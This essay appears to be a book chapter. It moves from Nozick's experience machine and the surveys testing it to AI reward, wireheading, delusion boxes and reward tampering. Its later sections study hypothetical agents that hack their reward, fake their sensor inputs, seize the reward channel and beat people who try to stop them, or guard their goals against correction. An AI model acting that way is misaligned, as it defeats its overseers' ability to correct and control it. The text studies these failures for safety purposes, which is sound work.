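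Matthew Silverstein defends a strong version of this reply, on which the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who turn down the machine seem to be counterexamples, since they knowingly choose less pleasure. Silverstein then has to say that they unconsciously desire pleasure. A weaker version is easier to believe. People delay going to the dentist to avoid a moment's discomfort, and the thought of climbing into a tank might deter them in the same way, even though Nozick tells them to disregard it.

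Nozick rejects the instrumental explanation in a later text from 1989. He asks whether we would want our children to have very satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they never discovered, such as friends who only pretended to admire their work and children who secretly detested them. Few of us would call such a life wonderful. Nozick argues that people in this position feel pleasure because they think they are loved, and that they want this to be true. He adds that the connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

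The hedonist can treat this example with the same suspicion. Most deceptions on that scale come to light and cause great misery, and we may be unable to ignore that when we imagine one that does neither.

The most researched reply is that people refuse the machine simply because they prefer to keep the life they have. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. Everyone who reads Nozick's question believes they live in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping their current life.

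### Reversing the question

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this explanation by turning the question round. Participants imagined learning from a reliable source that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and then decided whether to unplug. Different groups, each of 24 students, read different descriptions of the life waiting outside:

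| Life outside the machine | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Not at all like the life so far, with no other details | 59% |

De Brigard concludes that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether real or virtual, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is therefore not evidence that they value reality.

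Accounts of this experiment often give only the prison result, where 13% chose reality. That version is the least informative, because someone could value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it. The Monaco version is a better test because life outside is both real and very pleasant. Nozick and the hedonist would each expect most people to leave, yet half stayed. With only 24 people, however, the true share who would stay could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

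Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises the more basic objection that reversing the question doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine then becomes the status quo and the bias favours staying in it. The reversed cases suggest that the bias exists, but they can't show what people would choose without it.

### A choice with no status quo

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to write a scenario that favours neither side. He gave each student in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, one of seven versions of the question. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

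In the new version, a stranger called Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris. About 55% chose the machine.

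This is roughly 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version, but status quo bias may explain only part of the rise. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to removing distractions from the story, then 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly.

Rowland points out that life in the machine was also far more enjoyable for Boris than reality. Suppose a life is worth

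P + kC

where P is the pleasure in it, C is 1 for a life in reality and 0 for a life in the machine, and k is how much contact with reality is worth. The hedonist claims that k is zero. But choosing the machine for Boris shows only that k is smaller than the difference in pleasure, and many people who value reality for its own sake could accept that.

Rowland made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online to choose between them. Seventy-three chose reality, and most of these explained that reality matters in itself. Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

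This lopsided result is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, because of what is known as the freebie problem. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone who was 95% sure that k is zero should choose it, on the small chance that k isn't zero. Rowland's survey therefore can't distinguish people who firmly value reality from people who merely aren't certain that it has no value.

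### Real people or enhanced copies

People might also refuse the machine because they don't want to lose the people they know. Weijers tested this in two further surveys of American adults. In the first, 140 people considered a machine that serves only one user but provides enhanced versions of all their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept a place. In the second, 101 people considered the same machine but learned that their family and friends had all gone into their own machines and would be permanently out of contact, and 68% said they should accept.

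Weijers thinks the 42% result weakens the argument that uses the machine against hedonism. The rise to 68% seems to support that argument. The machine offered the same experiences in both surveys, including the experience of being with friends. If people were more willing to enter once their real friends had gone, then they had apparently stayed out partly because they wanted contact with those particular people, and not only the feeling of that contact. A hedonist could answer that respondents were still thinking about their duties to others, although the survey told them not to.

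De Brigard still holds his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as an explanation for refusing the machine and points to people who find meaning in online virtual worlds such as Second Life. This example is ambiguous because other real people use Second Life too. Nozick allowed that a machine might be less objectionable if everyone floated in the same tank and shared a single illusion.

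These surveys offer evidence about what people prefer and why, but they can't establish what is good. If a bias explains a preference, that removes an objection to hedonism but doesn't support it. Weijers says his own scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. Asking experts instead doesn't seem to help much, since Löhr found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the question. The machine no longer looks like a quick refutation of hedonism. But most people seem to give some weight to contact with reality, though many will give it up for enough pleasure.

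### What it would take for a reward to be good

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learner follows the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain. Both the learner and the utilitarian use an immediate signal to judge which action will be best in the long run. The learner uses reward, and the utilitarian uses pleasure or pain. Roff expects familiar objections to utilitarianism to reappear as problems in AI safety, such as reward hacking.

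The comparison between a reinforcement learner and a utilitarian is right about how the two make decisions, but a utilitarian counts everybody's pleasure, while a reinforcement learner adds up only its own reward. Roff's example of a person who pushes into a queue because it benefits her fits an egoist better than a utilitarian.

There is also a difference between a feeling and a number. Nozick defines a pleasure as a feeling that someone desires at least partly for how it feels. Reward is whatever number the designers chose to have the agent maximise. To conclude that a robot with stuck dials contains something good, we need two premises:

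1. Pleasure is an intrinsic good.
2. The robot feels its reward signal as pleasure.

The first premise is weaker than hedonism. Pleasure is on Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, so someone who thinks there are many of them should also be glad if the robot is enjoying itself. Hedonism adds that no other kind of good could have been lost. Without the second premise, a reward of 6.32 is worth no more than the total on the useless counter.

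The second premise is hard to support. Haas mentions a theory that animals evolved mechanisms for turning what they sense into feelings of pleasure, but researchers still dispute where animals' rewards come from. In a machine, the designer writes the reward.

The size of the number is also partly arbitrary. If the care home's designers doubled every reward, the robot would behave exactly as before. If they subtracted 100 from the reward for each day, every day would score below zero and the robot would still make the same choices. So we cannot infer from the number or the behaviour it produces whether the robot is enjoying itself a little or a lot, or is in pain.

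It isn't even clear which number the robot would have to feel. In temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects its predictions by the error

δ = r + γW(s′) − W(s)

where r is the reward, W(s) is the total reward it expected from the old state, and W(s′) is what it expects from the new one. Haas reports that this algorithm closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals, which respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. Suppose an agent has wireheaded itself to a reward of 10 at every step, with γ at 0.9. Once it has learned to expect this, W is 100 in every state and the error is 10 + 90 − 100, or 0. If pleasure depended on the error instead of the reward, the agent would get the highest possible reward forever and soon feel nothing.

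Even if the robot feels its reward as pleasure, the usual way of adding up rewards could still misrepresent how well its life goes. Nozick observes that most of us would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness were the same. Discounting favours the life that gets less happy. With γ at 0.9, rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in that order, have a discounted sum of 5.23, while the same rewards in reverse order have a discounted sum of 5.61.

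### The robot's good and the residents' good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good for someone from what is intrinsically good in a moral sense. Health is good for a villain, but we might deny that the villain's health is a good thing. Similarly, stuck dials could be good for the robot without being what its designers wanted or what anyone should want.

A hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure has to add the robot's to the residents'. If each point of reward the robot feels is worth m, the value of a day is

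√h + √c + mR

On the best ordinary day this comes to 4.47 + 4.47m. Here is how that compares with two days on which the robot spends an hour fixing the dials:

| After fixing the dials | Value of the day | Better than the best ordinary day if |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands in a corridor | 6.32m | m is above about 2.4 |
| The robot divides the other nine hours evenly between health and company | 4.24 + 6.32m | m is above about 0.12 |

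So this hedonist may well want the robot to fix its dials in place, but would want it to go back to work afterwards, and with the dials stuck it has no reason to. The designers could also please the robot at no loss to the residents by leaving the dials alone and multiplying every reward by a large constant. The robot's pleasure, if it has any, is a reason to care about the robot, but a poor reason to let its reward stop depending on the residents.

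Few people seem attracted to a world that contains only pleasure. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked participants about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called it a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some participants may have imagined boredom, or felt disgust at the thought of something like heroin. This survey is therefore open to the same doubts as the others.

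Nozick's reasons for refusing may also not carry over to a robot, since it is hard to say whether a robot could have an interest in acting for itself or in contact with reality. Nozick did not assume an answer even for animals. He argued that we can't claim that only an animal's feelings limit what we may do to it until we know what else matters to people besides their experiences, and know that it doesn't matter to animals.

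### Reward as the target and reward as evidence

Whether the robot has failed by its own standards depends on how we understand reward. On the constitutive reading, reward is what the agent is optimising for, so a robot that sets its own dials to 10 has succeeded. Haas describes reward this way when she calls it a quantity of intrinsic desirability assigned to each state. On the evidential reading, the agent is optimising for something else and reward is fallible evidence of it, so the robot has only tampered with its evidence.

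Nozick and the hedonist disagree about happiness in much the same way. The hedonist thinks happiness is what makes a life good. Nozick concludes that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) defends the evidential reading as an account of natural minds. He starts from the difficulty of finding anything in us that could play the role of reward. It should be simple enough to be an inborn signal that drives learning, but it should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve.

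Inborn responses to food, sex and injury are simple enough to be our ultimate target, but if they were, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways to trigger them. The best life would then be spent pressing a button that produced the reward signal, as rats have done in brain-stimulation experiments. People treat such behaviour as a disorder and can often resist it when they think about it.

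The alternative is to identify reward with achieving the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. These are plausible things to aim at, but people have to learn them. The account is then circular, because people need a target in order to learn these goals, and the goals were supposed to provide that target.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the target is a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. A manufactured reward signal is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. Reasoning can also change our estimate of basic value directly. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it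 contains 600 calories.

In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines how much basic value each step has. The agent assigns a probability to each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each signal. Suppose the robot thinks its target is equally likely to be company or the sound of voices. It switches on the television and its reward rises. If it thinks the rise had a 90% chance if voices were the target and a 10% chance if company were, its probability for voices goes up to 90%. If it knows that the monitor wrongly classifies television as conversation, the rise was equally likely on both hypotheses, and the probability stays at 50%.

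A robot that sets its own dials knows that they would read 10 whatever its target was, so it learns nothing from them and has no reason to set them. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would therefore not wirehead. Some designs for artificial agents use the same idea.

He anticipates the objection that this is no longer reinforcement learning, and replies that the standard theory is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) also question the standard picture. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, they note that treating the field purely as reward maximisation requires assuming that an agent's current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Agents that construct their own states may never satisfy this assumption.

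The constitutive reading may also fit an ideal agent better than a trained one. According to *Reward Function Design*, agents that plan ahead generally judge their plans by a learned estimate of future reward rather than by the reward function itself. Training makes the estimate approximate the reward, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Such an agent might leave its dials alone because it had never learned that setting them yields reward.

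### Difficulties for the evidential reading

With enough evidence, De Font-Reaulx's agent comes to estimate basic value correctly, but only if it has a sound model of how its signals relate to its target and the signals are not systematically misleading. In his example, an agent's target is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar. Eating more sweets will not correct its mistake. More evidence will not help the robot with the television either if nobody has told it about the faulty monitor.

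The argument against wireheading also seems to need an agent that reasons about where its signals come from. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can estimate basic value too, provided the signal is right on average at each step. If a visit is worth 1 and produces a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the agent's estimate will approach 1. But this method adjusts the estimate the same way regardless of what caused the signal. If the robot sets its dials even once, perhaps by accident, it will learn to expect high reward from doing so again. Something else has to discount the signal, as the calorie count does with the doughnut. But the agent must already know that the calories count against eating the doughnut, and the account doesn't fully explain where such knowledge comes from.

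Even an agent that estimates basic value perfectly may not be pursuing anything good. Basic value is whatever quantity drives the agent's motivation in proportion to its size. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. That aim can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. The account also allows an agent's basic value to be its own pleasure, in which case pressing the button would involve no deception. A care-home robot with a badly chosen target could treat its reward as evidence, leave its dials alone, and still neglect the residents.

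## Wireheading: acting on the signal instead of the world

A robot that treats its reward as evidence about something else may have no reason to set the reward itself. Most theoretical work on wireheading concerns a simpler agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives. The name comes from experiments that stimulated rats' brains through a wire.

### From the rat to the delusion box

James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, and he then repeated the shocks only there. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Wireheading gets its name from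 the version in which the rat delivered the current itself by pressing a bar.

The experimenters installed the wire and provided the bar. The rat learned to press the bar by trial and error, presumably without knowing what the wire did. A capable artificial agent might instead work out, before ever trying it, that it could raise its reward by acting on the signal directly. Much of the disagreement about wireheading is over whether trained agents will do so.

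Ring and Orseau (2011) gave imaginary agents a similar opportunity in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can turn any observation into any other. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls this a precise analogy to the rat for agents that receive rewards. The idea also extends to agents that don't receive rewards, since they can still falsify their observations.

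Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that pursue different things:

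| Agent | What it pursues | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Yes | It can set the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, as soon as possible | Yes | Faking the observations is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make the box produce something easy to predict |
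| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently | Observations it has written itself tell it little about the world |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

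P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is 67% if honest work yields a reward of 0.5 on average, and 91% if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for the intended task only means that the agent may need more evidence before it switches.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If it could fake success in three steps and achieve it in ten, it would use the box once P exceeded 1/128.

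Using the box also affects agents differently. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace its reward and leave everything else as it is, so it can still see and plan. In a second version of the model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because once its reward is always 1, it can lose reward only if something changes the agent itself. So a wireheaded agent might not sit idle. A robot that had fixed its dials, for example, might spend its time protecting them.

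Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because they could not prove all of them rigorously. The result for the reinforcement-learning agent is the least surprising of the four, because they designed the agent to maximise a number and then let it set that number.

### A number for every state

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, supply a notation that separates what the agent should receive from what it does receive. Let s be the state of the world, including the agent's sensors, and let u\*(s) be its true utility. Someone who observes the state sends out an inner reward ř, and the agent receives an observed reward r:

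ř = u\*(s)

r = d(ř), where d depends on s

The function d is the "delusion function". If the sensors work, d leaves the inner reward unchanged. In one example, a chess judge gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent has reprogrammed its sensor to always report 1, d turns every inner reward into 1.

Now take the two steps together as one reward function, from the state to the number the agent receives. Like the care home's reward once the dials are stuck, it assigns a number to every state and leaves out nothing that matters, yet it fails both halves of tracking:

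| | Sensor works | Sensor stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wins | 1 | 1 |
| Agent loses | −1 | 1 |

With the sensor stuck, winning and losing earn the same reward, so the reward is not sensitive to the result. The reward also has an irrelevant dependence, because if the agent loses, breaking the sensor raises the reward from −1 to 1 without changing the result.

The judge's rule is faultless throughout, but an agent that maximises the number is maximising the output of the whole process, including the sensor.

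Everitt and Hutter show that having the agent evaluate states of the world instead of a signal isn't enough to prevent wireheading, because the condition of the sensors is part of the state. A designer could give an agent the utility function d(u′(s)), where u′ is some sensible measure of how the game went. This function has a value for every state, but the agent maximizes it by breaking its sensor. To avoid this, the utility function must also give the same value to any two states that differ only in the agent's sensors.

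They tested the ordinary reward maximiser in a toy world with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. The agent could go to any state, and it always chose one with the sensor stuck at 3. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the agent knew what reward it would receive in every state. The model also allows only one action and one reward. Africa and Ting extend the theory to tasks with many steps, and derive conditions under which manipulating the measurement is strictly better for the agent than doing the task.

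Treating reward as evidence doesn't automatically remove the incentive to wirehead either. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that assigns a 2/3 probability to its judge wanting it to win and 1/3 to its judge wanting it to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or lose, which is worth −1 if the judge wants a win and 1 if the judge wants a loss. An honest loss has an expected value of −1/3, so the neutral position is better.

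But the agent can also lose and set its sensor to 1. If the sensor were accurate, a reward of 1 after a loss would prove that the judge wanted a loss. An agent that updates its beliefs as though the sensor were accurate can predict that it will become certain it did the right thing, so it values this plan at 1 and chooses it. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. De Font-Reaulx's evidential agent avoids this mistake because it accounts for the possibility that it produced the evidence itself.

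### What counts as wireheading

The stuck chess sensor is wireheading on any definition, but other cases are harder to classify. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an AI that receives a reward of 1 when a human observer sees an apricot on a plate. The AI could take over the button the observer presses, or change how a press affects what the AI senses. It could also put a cheap fake apricot on the plate, in which case the observer, the button and the wiring would all work normally.

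One common definition is that an agent wireheads when it interferes with the process that measures its success. This definition covers the button and the wiring, but it covers the fake apricot only if fooling an observer counts as interference.

Wireheading can also be defined as exploiting a gap between the true utility, which depends on the world as it is, and a substitute utility, which depends on the agent's model of the world. The fake apricot fits this definition if the AI's model treats whatever the observer approves of as an apricot. A gap alone isn't enough, since ordinary mistakes create gaps too. In Hibbard's example, someone who takes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair has a badly wrong model, but he isn't wireheading.

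In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong objects to definitions that specify in advance which causal channel the agent must interfere with. His example is an AI that is meant to raise the air pressure so that people can enjoy better weather, but instead seals its barometer in a small pressurised chamber. The barometer correctly measures the pressure around it, and every causal link from the barometer to the reward is intact. A definition that requires a broken link would exclude this case, although it is as clear an example of wireheading as the stuck chess sensor.

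Armstrong's definition of wireheading is not limited to one particular channel. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal G, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure G", and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. "Narrow" means that the measuring system is much smaller than what it measures. If the AI pumped enough carbon dioxide into the atmosphere to raise the pressure everywhere, it would defeat the purpose of the goal. Armstrong counts this as a failure of alignment but not as wireheading, because the AI would have changed far more than a measurement.

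By this definition, leaving the television on in the care home is wireheading, because one television beside a monitor replaces the company of everyone in the building. Pressing the worthless counter is not wireheading, because nobody meant the counter to measure anything.

A drawback of this definition is that two people who disagree about what the designer wanted, or about how small "much smaller" is, may also disagree about whether an agent wireheaded. I don't think this matters much for a question about value, because anyone who asks whether a reward tracks what is valuable already has to say what is valuable.

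### The number on the box and the number in the camera

A designer sends a high reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent can never separate this message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designer, and no observation can refute this.

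Cohen and Hutter give a simple version in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and chooses actions to maximise it. So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera, and the agent has to predict which of the two its future rewards will match.

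What happens next depends on six assumptions about an advanced agent:

1. It can generate hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can. It will therefore think of both explanations.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. If finding out which explanation is right is worth more than it costs, the agent will find out.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera explanation. Otherwise it might dismiss it without a test.
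4. Testing the difference costs little, whichever explanation is right.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. This includes taking lasting control of what the camera sees.
6. It can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. This includes people who try to stop it.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run an experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives a reward equal to the number on the paper, which rules out the box explanation. No experiment could have ruled out the camera explanation, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records, and the last two assumptions imply that it will succeed.

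Designers face the same difficulty when they test a reward on a limited set of cases, as the feeding robot showed. Here they also can't correct the agent by lowering the number on the box, because the agent may already control what the camera sees.

The second and fourth assumptions are easier to accept if the agent plans over a long period. Suppose it can earn 0.6 a step by improving the world, or 1 a step by controlling the camera if the camera explanation is right. It gives that explanation only a 1% chance, and it must give up one step's reward to run the test. Over 1,000 steps, the agent earns 600 if it never runs the test and an expected 603.4 if it runs the test first. Over ten steps, it earns 6 without the test and an expected 5.44 with it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including a short planning horizon, imitation of humans and risk aversion.

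The third assumption is doubtful for some agents. An agent that has only seen chessboards could reasonably ignore the hypothesis that the world contains a computer with a memory cell that records who won, because the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard is much simpler. Cohen expects this protection to disappear for agents that do useful work in the physical world, because they have to model physical things anyway, including their own hardware.

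Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would be deadly. It could always use more energy to make it slightly more likely that the camera sees a 1 forever, for example by protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would never stop trying and would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth. The agent resembles Ring and Orseau's agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, but this conclusion needs much stronger premises than the experiment with the paper does. The agent has to care about the very distant future and be able to defeat everyone else. Someone could doubt both premises and still accept that a capable planner would cover the box.

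### Does training make an agent want reward?

All of these agents maximise reward by definition. The researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents generally don't, because reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can do only one.

His argument is about methods that simply make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, like the one Africa and Ting used. These methods don't require the agent to have any idea of reward. Suppose people press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so it would put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about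 putting away rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

Hibbard had described his own motives in much the same way. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

Turner rejects the objection that selecting agents for high reward should produce agents that want reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is also the only red object, training favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek the goal. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

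Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. People can avoid cocaine addiction by never taking cocaine, however rewarding it might be. Similarly, an agent that never sets its dials never receives the reward that would reinforce doing so.

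This part of the argument depends on what happens during training. The rat did experience the current, and then sought more of it. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early on would become more likely to hit it again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. Designers can do that with a literal button, but it is harder when the equivalent is an unnoticed fault in the monitoring.

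### Agents that have to learn what pays

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. One example is an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with only 50 attempts at each. To score well, it must use its early rewards to work out what produces reward in each game, and then do that. Cohen thinks an agent that had learned this strategy would try it elsewhere too and find that it worked. The agent might have some further reason for wanting a high score, but its behaviour would be the same.

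A simple experiment with two levers shows how training can produce such an agent. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none, and at some point the rewards swap. A small network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and after the swap it keeps pulling that lever until further training slowly changes its behavior. If a network has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input and has trained through many swaps, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches without further training. The same training method, which involves no planning, can produce both networks, but the second has learned to follow the reward.

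This is a good answer to the claim that such methods can't produce agents that pursue reward. But it doesn't show that the second network would wirehead, because that network has learned only to choose between levers. Even if it could also set the dials, it would still have to try them or predict how much reward setting them would bring.

Cohen also rejects Turner's comparison with people. Turner thinks human values come largely from reinforcement, so if people rarely seek reward for its own sake, trained agents may not either. Cohen answers that evolution also gave people some desires directly, such as sexual attraction, which they feel before they have had any rewarding sexual experience. If he is right, people's lack of interest in wireheading is only weak evidence that an agent without such desires wouldn't seek reward, though this doesn't show that the agent would.

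### Agents that plan with learned desires

Steven Byrnes considers a different kind of agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which predates Turner's essay and largely agrees with it. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and judges those results by desires it has learned from past rewards. Byrnes compares such an agent to a planner with a simple-minded demon in its head. Whenever the reward is higher or lower than the planner expected, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about.

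If the planner happens to be thinking about the reward signal, the demon may make the signal itself desirable, but food, friendship and many other things will get credit as well. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, and he expects artificial agents of this kind to be similar.

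He also suggests that the signal may get little credit because the demon acts only on prediction errors, so the first idea that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns early that sweets are rewarding, and later that certain brain signals accompany them. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so no error is left to make the signals desirable.

In the care home, a robot that has learned to expect 4.47 from an evenly split day, and gets 4.47, has no prediction error to learn from. Discovering that a number in its memory rises at the same time doesn't change what it desires. But if it sets the dials once and gets 6.32, the error is 1.85. If the robot was thinking about the dials, it credits them with the extra reward, and they become more desirable. The first idea keeps its advantage only while it predicts the reward correctly, and successful wireheading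 makes its predictions wrong.

Byrnes raises another problem, which arises even if the agent doesn't desire reward. A planner that understands the demon will by default want to sabotage it, because the demon might change what the planner now cares about. Byrnes similarly wouldn't want his own brain to make him gradually stop loving his children. An agent could therefore seize control of its reward process to keep its present goals. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope makes the same point about the reward button. So even if Turner is right about what agents want, designers still have to protect the reward process from an agent defending its current goals, which might or might not be good.

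### Which agents each argument covers

Cohen's argument applies best to an agent that chooses actions by predicting future reward, looks far ahead, and keeps learning about its reward while it acts. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead but denies that real training produces anything that approaches AIXI. His own argument applies best to a system whose habits come from past reinforcement and which does little planning when it acts. Such a system may receive no reward after training.

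Many systems are somewhere between these. A board-game program like AlphaZero searches through possible moves and compares how likely each is to lead to a win. Turner doubts that such a search amounts to pursuing reward, because a learned network judges the positions. Others reply that the program picks the moves with the highest predicted reward, which is what pursuing reward means. According to Byrnes, the answer depends on what the learned predictions are about. If they are about positions on a board, the program will try to win games and won't try to change the memory cell that stores the result.

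A system can also select for reward even when no part of it seeks reward. Some developers have a language model write several answers and use a reward model to pick the one with the highest score. The language model may not seek a high score, but the whole system still favours answers that the reward model overrates.

Language models are a difficult case for Turner's argument because they learn from huge amounts of text in pretraining, before reinforcement begins. In 2022 he saw no more reason for an untrained agent to start out thinking about reward than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining could make thoughts about reward available from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. A model that solves problems to get the right answer and one that solves them to get reward receive the same reinforcement as long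 as right answers earn the reward. Only a task where the right answer and the rewarded answer differ could show which kind of model the training had produced.

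## Reward tampering and the designs meant to prevent it

Designers can ask what kind of agent would gain nothing from interfering with its reward without first settling what trained agents want. Everitt and colleagues expect that sufficiently capable agents may find ways around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process, so they look for designs that give the agent no motive to tamper. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. An agent with no instrumental goal to tamper might still do so by accident, but greater intelligence would not give it a reason to try.

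### Where an agent can tamper

An agent can alter the program that computes its reward, the feedback that shapes the program, or the information that the program receives. Everitt and colleagues give examples of each:

- The implemented reward function. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly.
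- The feedback. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update and install a reward function that always gives the maximum.
- The inputs. A self-driving car could find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

They classify feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, since both leave the agent with a different reward function, and they treat input tampering separately.

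An agent can influence its reward function or the function's inputs without tampering with them. A robot changes what its camera records whenever it turns its head, but it tampers with its inputs only if it changes the relationship between the task and the observations beyond the range the designer intended, for example by putting a photograph in front of the lens. Similarly, a user hopes that the implemented function will come to match the intended one under certain conditions, such as the agent not avoiding the people who correct it. The agent tampers with the function if it makes one of those conditions fail. Observers can't tell whether an agent is tampering unless they know both which part of the world serves as the reward function and what the user assumed.

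Pressing the care home's worthless counter isn't tampering, because it alters neither the rule nor the monitors.

### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues draw each situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Designers want the agent to earn reward along this path:

action → state of the world → reward

If the agent can change the implemented reward function, there is a second path:

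action → implemented reward function → reward

And if the function depends on observations that the agent can distort, there is a third:

action → relation between world and observations → observations → reward

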